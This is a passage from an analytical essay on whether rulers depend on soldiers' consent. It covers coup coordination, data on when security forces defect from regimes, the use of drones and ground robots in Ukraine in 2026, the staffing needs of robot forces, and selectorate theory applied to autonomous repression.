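In both models, the population has no direct share in the soldiers' leverage. The officers bargain for budgets, businesses and legal immunity, and a ruler who can provide these usually gets obedience. He can't escape the problem by relying on secret police instead, because security agents can also use their position to gain political influence or enrich themselves (Dragu and Przeworski 2018, *Preventive Repression*). Ordinary people benefit from the soldiers' leverage only when the ruler can't provide enough, or when the soldiers want something that he can't give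 them.

### Guessing what the others will do

In these models the army is a single actor, but a real army consists of thousands of people who can't be sure what the others will do. A soldier who refuses an order can expect a court martial if he is alone, but may become a hero if everyone else refuses too.

Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, based his theory of coups on this uncertainty. For *Seizing power* (Singh), he collected data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed coup participants for 300 hours. He concluded that a coup is a *coordination game*, in which each person wants to do what most others will do. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), he explained that officers don't want to end up on the losing side or drag the country into a civil war. Some told him they had backed the side that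 seemed to be winning even though they preferred the other.

The same reasoning applies to an order to fire on a crowd. Suppose a soldier hates the order. He gains 1 if he and his comrades all refuse, but loses 9 if he refuses and they obey. He should refuse only if he is more than 90% sure that they will refuse too. An army in which every soldier privately opposes the order may therefore carry it out. But a rumour that makes the soldiers slightly more confident that the others will refuse may be enough to make them refuse.

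Both sides in a coup therefore try to look as if they have already won. Singh advises plotters to seize the main broadcasting station and announce that the whole army supports them, without spending time arguing that their cause is just. Generals succeed more often than junior officers, partly because other officers are more likely to believe them.

Singh's best-known case is Moscow in August 1991, when the heads of the Soviet army, police and KGB detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into the city. Orbach (2017) describes what followed in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a review of Singh's book. The plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who was holding out in the parliament building. But Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters became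 almost certain that their soldiers would not obey, and called off the attack on parliament at the last moment. Two years later Yeltsin ordered the army to shell the same building, and it did so after some hesitation.

Orbach, a historian, accepts much of this theory but thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. The officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 told their colleagues that the whole army was with them. After news spread that Hitler had survived, few believed them, because everyone assumed ordinary soldiers would not act against him while he lived. In Japan in 1936, the emperor's personal order turned the army against a rebellion. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels took over a television station, as Singh would have recommended, but President Erdoğan spoke to the country through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. What soldiers expect of each other seems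 to depend partly on whom they all regard as the rightful ruler and partly on how the public behaves.

About half of the coup attempts during the Cold War succeeded, according to Singh. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters wait until their chances of success justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate mostly reflects how much risk they will accept. It doesn't mean that a typical ruler had an even chance of surviving a plot.

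### How often armies refuse

The most widely cited figures on defection come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence between 1900 and 2006. Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth recorded whether each government's security forces had suffered large-scale breakdowns in carrying out orders, and left out routine desertions by individuals.

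Stephan and Chenoweth write that nonviolent campaigns were 46 times likelier to succeed when such defections occurred. This figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If a campaign had an even chance of success without defections, they would raise its odds to about 46 to 1, or a 98% chance, leaving aside partial successes. Among all campaigns that met with violent repression, including armed ones, defections multiplied the odds of success by only about 4.4. Defections occurred in 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half succeeded without them.

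Soldiers may also defect because the regime is already losing. Stephan and Chenoweth have one observation for each campaign, from the year in which it peaked, and they count any defection up to the campaign's end. A mutiny that brings down a president therefore looks the same in their data as one that begins just after he has fled. If Singh is right about how officers choose sides, the second kind should be common. The figure of 46, which rests on only 94 campaigns, suggests that very few campaigns failed once the security forces had defected, as we would expect if many soldiers wait to see who is winning. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design can't establish cause.

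Researchers also disagree about whether peaceful protest makes defection more likely. The 2008 article found no statistically significant difference in defection between violent and nonviolent campaigns. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026), in *Disaggregating Defection*, think earlier studies got mixed results because they lumped different kinds of disloyalty together. They found that nonviolent campaigns make soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while violent campaigns make them more likely to desert or change sides.

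Chenoweth and Stephan published a book under the same title in 2011. *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein 2026) reports that the book misstated some results, and that the large advantage it found for nonviolent campaigns over violent ones does not hold under reasonable changes to the statistical analysis. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. The criticism does not directly concern defection, but it is another reason not to rely on the exact size of these effects.

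Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, come closer to the question of whether soldiers obey. They studied the *dictator's endgame*, their term for a crisis in which a mostly peaceful mass movement demands that a ruler step down, the police have failed to contain it, and the ruler needs the army to stay in power. They found 40 such crises between 1946 and 2014. Their list of cases gives the following totals.

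| What the army did | Cases | Ruler gone within a year | Transition to democracy within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used large-scale violence against protesters | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Refused to, or supported the protesters | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 2 |

In the 40 cases, armies turned on the ruler slightly more often than they defended him, but these were crises in which the regime was already in serious trouble. The cases exclude protests that the police crushed early and protests that never began because people expected the army to shoot, so soldiers in general are probably more obedient than the cases suggest. Croissant and colleagues also cite data showing that only 7% of the autocrats who lost power between 1950 and 2012 fell to nonviolent mass protests, whereas a third fell to coups.

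### Who fired and who did not

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. Police, soldiers and factory militiamen were waiting for them, and many marchers feared a massacre like the one in Beijing four months earlier. The leadership in Berlin sent no clear order to use force. Local officials saw the size of the crowd and told their men to hold back, and the leadership approved the decision only afterwards. Nobody gave a final order to fire, so it isn't known whether the men would have obeyed one, although people often remember Leipzig as a refusal to shoot. Nine days later the Party leader, Erich Honecker, resigned under pressure from colleagues who feared that his hard line would drive them all from power.

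In May 1989 China's leaders ordered the army into Beijing to enforce martial law. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army and was one of the most senior field commanders near the capital, received the instruction orally on 18 May and refused on principle to lead his troops in. His superiors replaced him, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. The 38th Army went in under other officers, and on the night of 3 June its soldiers fired on crowds in the west of the city. Troops killed hundreds of unarmed people. According to Croissant and colleagues, there were isolated reports of soldiers fraternising with demonstrators, but no intact unit joined them.

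In Madagascar, soldiers' refusal to act against protesters led to the president's fall within days. Young people had been protesting since late September 2025 about cuts to water and electricity, and the security forces had used deadly force against them. On 11 October soldiers from CAPSAT, an army unit responsible for personnel and administration, called on their comrades not to shoot and joined the crowd in the capital. The next day the unit claimed command of all the armed forces. President Andry Rajoelina fled. The soldiers' disobedience protected the protesters, but it also led to military rule when a CAPSAT colonel, Michael Randrianirina, took power on 14 October. The same unit had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009.

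Protests over the collapse of Iran's currency began in late December 2025 and spread across the country. On 8 and 9 January 2026, the Revolutionary Guards, the Basij militia and the police shot into crowds in many cities while the government cut off the internet. The government admitted to more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups counted thousands more. No large unit of the security forces openly changed sides.

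Recruitment helps to explain the difference. The Revolutionary Guards select recruits for ideological commitment and exist alongside a regular army that relies on conscripts. In the 40 endgames, the army used violence in 11 of the 17 cases in which the ruler had filled its command with people from his own sect, region or other loyal group, but in only 8 of the other 23. Creating a rival force to balance the army worked less well. Only 12 of the 28 rulers who had done this got their armies to defend them, perhaps because the regular soldiers resented the favoured force, though in Iran the favoured force did the shooting itself.

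Pay and fear of punishment also keep officers loyal to a ruler. In *The "dictator's endgame"*, Croissant and colleagues compared Burma in 1988, Sudan in 1985 and East Germany in 1989, and found that armies defend a dictator when their leaders' safety and income depend on his survival. Iran's Revolutionary Guards own a large part of the country's economy and could expect to lose it, and perhaps their lives, if the regime fell. East Germany's army had stayed out of domestic repression and had much less to fear from a new government. Among the armies in the endgames, 14 of the 25 with bad human rights records used violence (56%), compared with 5 of the 15 others (33%), so soldiers who have committed one massacre may be easier to persuade to commit another.

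Another explanation, found in many accounts of 1989, is that soldiers won't shoot people like themselves. Rulers act as if they believe it. When the first columns entered Beijing in May, residents surrounded the vehicles and argued with the soldiers, who withdrew. The leadership brought in units from many parts of the country for the second attempt. South Korea's military rulers sent troops from a rival region to Kwangju in 1980, and Bahrain's Sunni monarchy recruits Sunnis from abroad to control a mostly Shia population.

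This explanation has little support in the data. The protesters were a broad mix of people, not too different from the soldiers, in 19 of the 21 cases in which the army defected, but also in 15 of the 19 in which it used violence. Most of the Iranians whom the Guards shot spoke the same language as the men who shot them. Social distance probably makes killing easier, but soldiers may still shoot people who are similar to them.

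These cases fit better with the idea that soldiers act on what they expect other soldiers to do. In Leipzig the leadership was divided, and Soviet troops, who had crushed the East German rising of 1953, stayed in their barracks. The plotters in Moscow sounded unsure and faced a rival who claimed to be the lawful authority. CAPSAT made its refusal public and then declared that it already controlled the army, much as Singh would advise. Xu refused in private, and the leadership removed him before his example could spread. Iran's leaders stayed united in public and cut communications, which made it harder for soldiers with doubts to learn whether others shared them.

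### What obedience is worth to a ruler

Most of these rulers lost power even when their soldiers fired on the crowd. Of the 19 whose armies used large-scale violence, 12 were out of office within a year. In Poland in 1970, the army and police violently put down a shipyard workers' uprising, and the Party leader's own colleagues then pushed him out. In Thailand, the king stepped in after soldiers killed demonstrators in 1973 and again in 1992. These rulers had obedient soldiers but lost the support of other people they needed.

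The same figures give a rough estimate of how much the possibility of refusal mattered. If all 40 armies had fired, and their rulers had lost power at the same rate as those whose armies did fire, about 25 rulers would have fallen within a year instead of 31. Transitions to democracy would have dropped by almost half, from 19 to 10 or 11.

Both figures could be too high or too low. Armies may have fired mainly on behalf of rulers who were already stronger, in which case obedience would have helped weaker rulers less. But some rulers fell because soldiers who had fired at first later changed their minds. In Venezuela in 1958, part of the army attacked the protesters before mutinies drove President Marcos Pérez Jiménez into exile, and Libya's army split in 2011. A force that kept obeying might have kept such rulers in power.

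Any particular crowd therefore can't rely on soldiers refusing to fire. When a ruler's survival depends on it, the army fires about half the time, and one officer refusing, even a general, rarely stops it. The possibility of refusal restrains rulers more consistently, because they have to pay their soldiers, watch them and sometimes keep them too weak to be useful. It can also deter rulers from giving the order at all, as it did the plotters in Moscow, and counts of massacres and mutinies leave out such cases.

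## How far machines now replace people in combat

Rulers have to pay soldiers, watch them and worry about whether they will shoot, which gives them a reason to want machines instead. Premise 3 of the argument is that machines can do the soldiers' work, and the war in Ukraine is the largest test of that premise so far.

A robot can replace a soldier at the front and still need an operator. Even a robot that works without an operator needs mechanics, armourers, lorry drivers and factory workers. By late 2026 Ukraine was using robots for a large part of the work in a few front-line jobs, but it had only begun to replace operators, and its drone units were recruiting thousands of people.

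### Supplies and casualties

Ground robots came into wide use because small flying drones made it deadly to drive near the front. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that the kill zone in Ukraine grew within a year from a few kilometres to as much as 15 or 20. Jamming doesn't stop drones that are controlled through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. Many Ukrainian soldiers were killed or wounded while moving in and out of their positions, and units lost so many pick-up trucks that they ran short. A low robot on wheels or tracks can make the same trips while its driver sits in a shelter.

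Ukrainian industry delivered 2,000 ground robots to front-line units in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. The Defence Ministry had signed contracts for more than 22,000 by July 2026, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал's *Более 16 600 миссий за июнь* (2026). The ministry counted 7,511 missions in January and 31,398 in October, a rise of about 17% a month (Farrell, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, 2026). The count rose every month from January to August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026).

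The ministry takes these numbers from Delta, the army's battlefield software. Units earn points for each successful mission they log, which they can spend on equipment, so part of the growth may come from more diligent logging. The monthly totals also mainly measure deliveries and evacuations, so they are a poor guide to how often robots fight.

Robots now handle most front-line logistics in some parts of the Ukrainian front. A colonel told the Lowy Institute, for an article on robots in attack, that robots handled 70% of his brigade's front-line logistics. Andrii Kupriianov, a battalion commander, put the share across the Third Army Corps at about 80% in an interview summarised in EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). The Modern War Institute puts it at 90% for the embattled cities of Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad. All three figures come from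 places where robots are unusually common or the roads unusually dangerous, so the national share is probably lower.

The Lowy article also includes a rare record of one robot's use over a month. A Termit, a small tracked carrier, made 18 trips and was moving for 88.5 hours, about 12% of the month. At that pace, about 1,750 robots could have completed all of October's missions, yet Ukraine had received 15,000 in 2025 alone. Most of the others must have been wrecked, under repair, in reserve, used for tasks outside the count, or much less active than this one.

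That comparison is only indirect evidence of losses, but soldiers' accounts suggest that losses are heavy. A Ukrainian soldier told Small Wars Journal (2025) that small attack drones were "the number-one threat" to ground robots, and units avoided driving the robots in daylight. Figures for Russian robots are inconsistent. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 of them in 2026, but the Ukrainian General Staff's tally since 2022 was only 3,213 (Vivdych, 2026). The larger number may include damaged robots or repeat hits on the same robot.

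The robots can be worth using even if many are lost. War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, points out that a robot that has already evacuated a wounded soldier may have been worth its price even if a drone destroys it on the next trip. But each loss takes up operators' time and a factory has to build a replacement, which affects how many people such a force needs.

### Attacks without infantry

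Ukrainian units have attacked with machines alone since at least December 2024, when the Khartiia Brigade sent ground robots and flying drones against Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade announced that its drones and explosive-laden robots had made Russian soldiers surrender a fortified position without any Ukrainian infantry. Robots have also defended positions, and the Lowy Institute reports that one armed with a machine gun held a position for about 45 days. Soldiers did not have to stay in the trench, but people still had to reload the gun and charge the batteries.

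The largest operation of this kind was Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counteroffensive near the town of Lyman between March and October 2026. In July, a heavy bomber drone carried a ground robot into action there. *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* (Axe, 2026) describes this as apparently the first all-robot air assault. Kupriianov described a similar flight that dropped a small robot full of explosives behind Russian positions.

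Taking the ground still required soldiers, however. Axe (2026) stresses in *Armored assaults aren't dead* that after robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers, soldiers had to ride in on armoured trucks and hold the captured ground. The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) likewise describes robots breaking into Russian lines and opening the way for infantry.

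Estimates of Vivaldi's gains vary widely. The Third Army Corps claimed 277 square kilometres and 16 settlements, whereas Axe puts the area at about 88 square kilometres. Christopher Tuck of King's College London told Reuters that Vivaldi was a local success and not a decisive change in the war.

A later all-robot assault failed. In early November, Russian Telegram channels reported that 28 armed robots had advanced on positions near Lyman. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* lists two robots with automatic grenade launchers, 18 with two AT-4 anti-tank weapons each, and eight rolling bombs. An AT-4 fires only once, so the 18 robots had 36 shots in total. The Russians said they had repelled the attack. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that Russian drones won, but thinks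 a later attempt might get through.

If 28 soldiers had made that attack and failed, many of them would probably have died. Because Ukraine used robots, it lost equipment instead and could try again. Robots therefore let commanders attempt attacks that they would consider too dangerous for soldiers.

### How much the machines do by themselves

Most of these machines are remotely operated, but Ганжа (2026), in *Україна щодня застосовує понад 1000 роботів*, cites a report in the German newspaper Bild that some attack Russian positions by themselves. The report also says Ukraine uses more than 1,000 ground robots a day, which fits the ministry's count, which averaged 1,013 missions a day in October. It gives no number for the autonomous attacks, so they could be routine or a handful of trials.

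Autonomy is more common in the last moments of a drone's flight. A pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen, and software steers the drone for the final few hundred metres, where jamming is often strongest, which makes a hit more likely. But the pilot still has to launch the drone, fly it to the area and find something to attack, so the crew stays the same size. Like the Korean sniper stations, this kind of autonomy does little to reduce the state's need for people.

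For a state's use of armed force to stop depending on the size of its population, one person would have to supervise many machines that could travel, search and deal with surprises without help. This is difficult with ground robots because they get stuck, tip over and lose their signal behind hills and buildings. Reuters reported that many of the strike drones and other machines in Vivaldi relied on Starshield, the government version of SpaceX's satellite network. A better link protects operators by letting them sit further away, but it doesn't reduce the number needed.

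### The people in drone units

Drones now cause most of the casualties in the war in Ukraine. Ukraine's Defence Ministry claimed that they killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026 (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). President Volodymyr Zelensky put the drones' share of Russian losses at the front at 90% in March (NV, *Brovdi touts 'Standard 10' to boost Russian losses via drone crews*). Both figures are Ukrainian claims about Russian losses, but drones are also the main killer in Kingston's lower estimate.

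The share of casualties a weapon causes is a poor guide to how many people an army needs. Artillery caused most of the battlefield casualties in both world wars, when armies were larger than ever before. Much of the work that drones have taken over in Ukraine was done by artillery gunners, whose fire did not remove the need for soldiers to occupy the trenches.

Drone units also need people to run them. A small attack drone typically has a crew of two to four, who share the flying, navigation and handling of explosives, and usually fly one drone at a time. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, Ukraine's best drone units grew from companies of up to 100 people into battalions of about 500, and then into brigades.

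Ukraine also has a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. According to RBC-Ukraine, its commander, Robert Brovdi, told Reuters that the branch makes up 2.5% of the armed forces and causes about a third of Russian losses. He wants to raise its share to 5%. Zelensky put the armed forces at 880,000 in January 2025, so the branch would have about 22,000 people now and 44,000 at the higher share, not counting the drone crews in ordinary brigades.

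If Brovdi is right, this branch causes about 13 times as many Russian losses as its share of the army would suggest. That figure somewhat overstates the branch's own contribution, because it gives no credit to the other Ukrainian soldiers who hold the line. The crews find so many targets partly because Russian infantry must cross open ground to attack that line.

Russia's drone forces are larger. They passed 100,000 people in the spring of 2026, according to Brovdi in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says*. Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, warned that Russia planned to have 165,500 by the end of the year, according to UNITED24 Media. Both men wanted their allies to take Russia seriously, so their figures may be high. But if Russia has come close to that target, its drone operators and support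 staff outnumber the whole British Army by about two to one.

### Infantry and conscription

Ukraine turned to machines largely because it could not get enough soldiers. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in early 2026 front-line units often had only 50% to 60% of their intended personnel, and that in some sectors at most 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Analysts put the overall shortage at 300,000. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in January that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and around two million men were evading mobilisation.

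These figures support both sides of the debate. A dozen people could not have held such a stretch without drones, mines and sensors, so machines have replaced infantry there. But the gaps in the line let small groups of Russians through, and the Ukrainian army would fill those gaps with soldiers if it could. Ukraine lowered the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25 in 2024, when it was already making drones in huge numbers.

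Russia is even further from replacing its infantry. Harding (2026) points out in *Rise of the machines* that it still sends thousands of troops to take villages and small towns. After the mobilisation of 300,000 men in the autumn of 2022 led large numbers of people to flee abroad, the government relied mainly on signing bonuses to recruit soldiers. In some regions these came to several years' ordinary wages. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, such payments are a cheaper concession than the vote.

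It is unclear whether drones are killing Russian soldiers faster than the state can recruit them. Zelensky said in March that Russian losses equalled recruitment, but that the Russian force in Ukraine was still growing. In May, Brovdi said losses had exceeded reinforcements for five months in a row. Either way, Ukraine's drones have increased Russia's need for men. A ruler who fights an enemy with many robots may therefore have to bargain for more soldiers.

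Some Ukrainian commanders expect the need for infantry to fall steeply. Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, predicted that units making full use of ground robots could manage with up to 30% fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually perhaps 80% fewer. The Lowy Institute, which reports this, doesn't say how he arrived at the figures. An 80% cut in front-line infantry would shrink the army as a whole by much less, because most soldiers in a modern army do other jobs. If a quarter of an army's people were front-line infantry, the army would shrink by a fifth, or by less if it had to add people to look after the robots.

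### How many people a robot force needs

Suppose, as an illustration, that an army keeps 1,000 machines on duty round the clock, with operators working in three shifts. If each machine needs its own operator, the army needs 3,000 operators. If one operator can supervise 50 machines, it needs 20 per shift, or 60 in total. One maintainer for every five machines would add 200 people in either case.

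| Machines per operator | Operators | Maintainers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 200 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| 50 | 60 | 200 | 260 |
| 500 | 6 | 200 | 206 |

In general, if one operator supervises *k* machines and each machine needs *m* maintainers, the number of people per machine is

3/*k* + *m*.

The first improvements in autonomy reduce the number of people needed the most. Going from one machine per operator to ten eliminates the need for 2,700 operators, whereas going from 50 to 500 eliminates the need for only 54. With 50 machines per operator, more than three-quarters of the people still needed are maintainers, and making the machines better at fighting will not reduce the number of maintainers. That would take machines that break down less or robots that repair other robots.

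Replacing lost machines requires more people. If each machine takes 40 hours of labour to build and lasts a month in combat, the army has to replace 1,000 a month, which takes 40,000 hours, or about 250 full-time workers. That is nearly as many people as the whole force of 260. If a machine lasts only ten days, replacing losses takes 750 workers. These figures exclude the people who mine the metals and make the chips and batteries.

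In practice, drones have needed far more people. In 2011 the US Air Force estimated that it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, including those who analysed its video, and 180 for the larger Reaper. At the Predator's ratio, keeping 1,000 drones constantly in the air would take 168,000 people. Small Ukrainian attack drones are far simpler, but each one in the air still takes a crew of two to four, far more than one person for every 50 drones.

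The example overstates how many operators ground robots need, because few of them work round the clock. If each moved only 12% of the time, as the Termit did, one operator could drive several in turn, even if the robots had no autonomy. Better scheduling could reduce the number of operators needed per robot before better software does. Scheduling wouldn't help in a major attack, when the army would want every robot to move at once.

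In the example, the army cuts its operators from 3,000 to 60 but keeps 200 maintainers. Operators could refuse an order to fire, while a refusal by maintainers, like a strike at a drone factory, would take effect slowly. The fall in operators therefore matters more to the consent version of the argument than the fall in total personnel, because a ruler might find 60 reliable people but would find it much harder to be sure of 3,000.

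### Humanoid soldiers

In September 2026 Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, challenged developers to achieve a "confirmed battlefield result using a humanoid robot" within six months. Reuters reported that month that China's military was working on humanoid robots for combat. The American company Foundation Robotics has won $24 million in research contracts to try out its humanoids with the US military, and two of its Phantom Mk1 robots have reportedly been tested in Ukraine.

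In *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, the defence analyst Jacob Parakilas (2026) doubts that humanoid robots will replace soldiers soon. Parakilas argues that wheeled and tracked robots are simpler and cheaper, have a lower profile and may survive longer. A humanoid also has to carry enough power to stay useful at the front and keep a link to its operator that jamming can't break. Power and communications limit wheeled robots too, so replacing wheels with legs wouldn't remove the main obstacles.

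His comparison is most convincing for the jobs that robots already do. A robot that carries ammunition across a field doesn't need hands. But a human shape might help with many of the jobs that still require infantry, such as climbing stairs, opening doors, searching cellars and using equipment made for people. Much the same is true of police work. A humanoid that could do these things reliably would matter more to the argument about rulers' need for their people than another 20,000 supply robots. A few trials and a six-month challenge are very early steps towards one.

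### Budgets and troop numbers in the United States and China

The United States spends far more per soldier than it did in 2008, according to figures in *Ghost in the Machine*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review (March 2025). In 2008 the country had about 1.5 million people on active duty and a base defence budget of roughly $480 billion. By 2024 it had 1.28 million, and the budget request was $895 billion. The budget per person rose from about $320,000 to $700,000, and inflation explains well under half of the increase. Nearly 40% of the 2025 request, $310 billion, was for developing and buying weapons and equipment.

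The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year, a little over 1% of its total request. In 2023 it announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones within two years, but according to press reports the Pentagon had received only hundreds by the deadline. China doesn't publish what it spends on military robots. It displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, armed robot dogs and large underwater drones at a parade in September 2025, and it still has about two million people in its armed forces.

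*Ghost in the Machine* argues against cutting troop numbers in the expectation that machines will make up the difference. Its evidence includes failed forecasts. In 2014 an American general, Robert Cone, suggested that robots could replace a quarter of US troops by 2030. In 2017 a former British intelligence analyst, John Bassett, predicted that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. Neither forecast is close to being right, although Cone's has four years left.

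The essay also compares robots to nuclear weapons in the 1950s, when President Eisenhower relied on those weapons to make up for having fewer soldiers than the Soviet Union. Some Americans thought the Army so outdated that the Air Force should absorb it. But nuclear weapons were no use in small wars, and by 1961 President Kennedy wanted forces that gave him more options. According to the essay, robots are likely to disappoint in a similar way. When two well-matched states fight for survival, each answers the other's machines with more machines, neither gains a lasting advantage, and both end up needing large numbers of people.

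So far the war in Ukraine has gone much as this argument predicts. Both sides have vast numbers of drones but are short of soldiers. But nuclear weapons are an imperfect precedent, because they could not do ordinary military tasks such as delivering food to a trench or clearing a minefield. Robots are taking over such tasks one at a time, and they made four times as many supply and evacuation trips in October as in January. The essay's argument is also about wars between equals, and it gives little reason to think that a state would need a mass army to use robots against a much weaker opponent or its own unarmed citizens.

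Troop cuts in Western countries are weak evidence that machines are replacing soldiers. The British Army shrank from 109,600 soldiers in 2000 to 76,950, long before it had robots to replace them. The US military missed its recruiting targets by 41,000 in 2023, mostly because too few young people wanted to join or qualified. Recruiting recovered in 2025, when the Army met its target of 61,000 four months early.

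### Numbers, consent and blood in late 2026

Of the ways a state depends on its population to fight, its need for soldiers to risk their lives has fallen most, though only for some soldiers. A robot that carries supplies through the kill zone spares a driver the trip, and no Ukrainian soldiers die when an attack by 28 robots fails. In 2024 Ukraine's General Staff estimated that systematic use of ground robots could cut losses in the units they support by up to 30%. The estimate came from a model, and even if it is right, at least 70% of the losses would remain. Drone crews are also among the enemy's preferred targets. Across the war as a whole, machines have shifted losses from one side to the other at least as much as they have prevented them. In March 2026 Russia had one of the largest drone forces in the world, yet more than 35,000 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded that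 month, by Ukraine's count.

States now depend a little less on having large numbers of soldiers. A few soldiers with drones can hold ground that once required a battalion, and robots have freed drivers and stretcher-bearers for other work. But the two states that use the most robots in combat have two of the largest armies in Europe and are still looking for recruits.

There is hardly any sign that machines have made states less dependent on their people's consent to fight. In Ukraine, 200,000 absent soldiers and two million draft evaders are enough to affect how the country fights, and their refusal to serve is one reason it has built so many robots. Ukraine still needs people to work with those machines. The Unmanned Systems Forces opened 15,000 new posts in October 2025, half of them for specialists from civilian life, according to Euromaidan Press' *Every second Russian will fall to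 drones*. Drone work appeals to some people who would do a great deal to avoid serving in a trench. So far, machines have helped the Ukrainian state mainly by letting it offer a kind of service that more people will accept.

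## Ruling and seizing power with fewer supporters

Robots could change politics inside a country well before they can replace an army. A ruler needs much less force to confront unarmed crowds, or to hold a capital for a few days while rivals decide what to do, than Ukraine needs at the front.

### Whom a ruler has to pay

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out *selectorate theory*, which explains how a ruler's policies depend on the number of supporters he needs. The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader or could come to have one. The *winning coalition* is the members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the voters, and the coalition may be nearly half of them. In a one-party state, millions may vote in rigged elections,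 while the leader depends on perhaps a thousand generals, police chiefs and officials.

The size of the coalition affects how a leader pays for its support. Suppose a country has 10 million people and its leader has £1 million to spend on staying in power. He can hand out the money, or he can spend it on clean water worth £5 million to the population as a whole, which is 50p each. If his coalition has 1,000 members, each gets £1,000 from the handout but only 50p from the water. If it has 4 million members, each gets 25p from the handout, so the water is the better buy. In general, if *N* is the population, *W* the size of the coalition and *b* the total benefit from each pound spent on public goods, supporters gain more from private payments when

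1/*W* > *b*/*N*.

In this country, that is true of any coalition smaller than two million. The book's model allows for diminishing returns, so leaders in it usually provide some of both.

The theory also explains why supporters stay loyal. A general who helps a challenger into office can't be sure of keeping his place, because the new leader may prefer other people. In the model, his chance of a place is *W*/*S*, where *S* is the size of the selectorate. If the leader needs 1,000 supporters and could draw them from 100,000 people, a defector has a 1% chance of joining the next coalition, so he will stay loyal for modest pay and the leader can keep the rest.

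If machines reduced the coalition from 1,000 people to 100, the leader would have even less reason to provide clean water. But the number of people who could replace coalition members might fall too. If only 1,000 people knew how to run the machines, each of the 100 would have a 10% chance of a place under a new leader, ten times the general's chance. They would have less to fear from betraying the leader, so he would have to pay each of them more. Selectorate theory therefore predicts that automation would be bad for the population, but not that it would always make the ruler safe.

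The evidence for the theory is mixed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of the book's statistical results disappear with proper controls for democracy. The scholars who proposed the theory replied with new tests that they said still supported it. The effect of a coalition's size is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that makes a country democratic, because nobody can count the people whose support a dictator needs.

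### Repression with fewer enforcers

Heather Roff applied selectorate theory to autonomous weapons in a 2016 post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. Most of the debate at the time was about war between states, but Roff expected authoritarian governments to buy such weapons, openly or on the black market, for use at home. A dictator has to reward the people who watch and frighten the population for him, and they can always ask for more. If autonomous weapons linked to facial recognition and online tracking could do this work, he could stop paying those people. He might also intimidate the rest of his coalition into supporting him.

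One objection is that a leader still needs a large bureaucracy, whose members want something in return. Roff accepts this, but replies that every past system of oppression has depended on people who are "easily corruptible, insincere, jealous, and fickle", so we can't learn from history how one without them would work. She concedes that people might eventually rise up. She thinks a leader's chances would depend partly on whether he had foreign aid or free resources, such as oil, which let him do without taxpayers as well.

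A dictator who can replace his enforcers with machines cannot necessarily do without the rest of his coalition. It usually includes provincial bosses, party officials and businessmen who were never enforcers, and armed machines do not replace a governor who delivers a province's taxes. The dictator could use the machines to threaten the governor more easily, but a frightened governor has a reason to conspire, and the people who run the machines would be the obvious ones to approach.

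A commenter on the post offered a version that needs no great advance in technology, in which people still operate the riot-control robots. The government would need fewer operators than riot police and could check digital records of what each one did. It could also put them all in a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could watch over many unarmed operators. Because no officer would be in danger, the robots could wait longer before using force and so create fewer martyrs. In selectorate terms, the government would still need the loyalists in its coalition but not the operators.

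This version is more convincing because it relies only on remote control and close supervision. Distance may also make people more obedient. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s, 65% of participants gave what they believed was the strongest electric shock to a man in another room, but only 30% did so when they had to press his hand onto the shock plate. An operator who sees a crowd on a screen is closer to the first situation. But the digital records could later serve as evidence in court. After 1990, German courts convicted former East German border guards of killings at the Wall, and an operator who expects the regime to fall might fear prosecution too.

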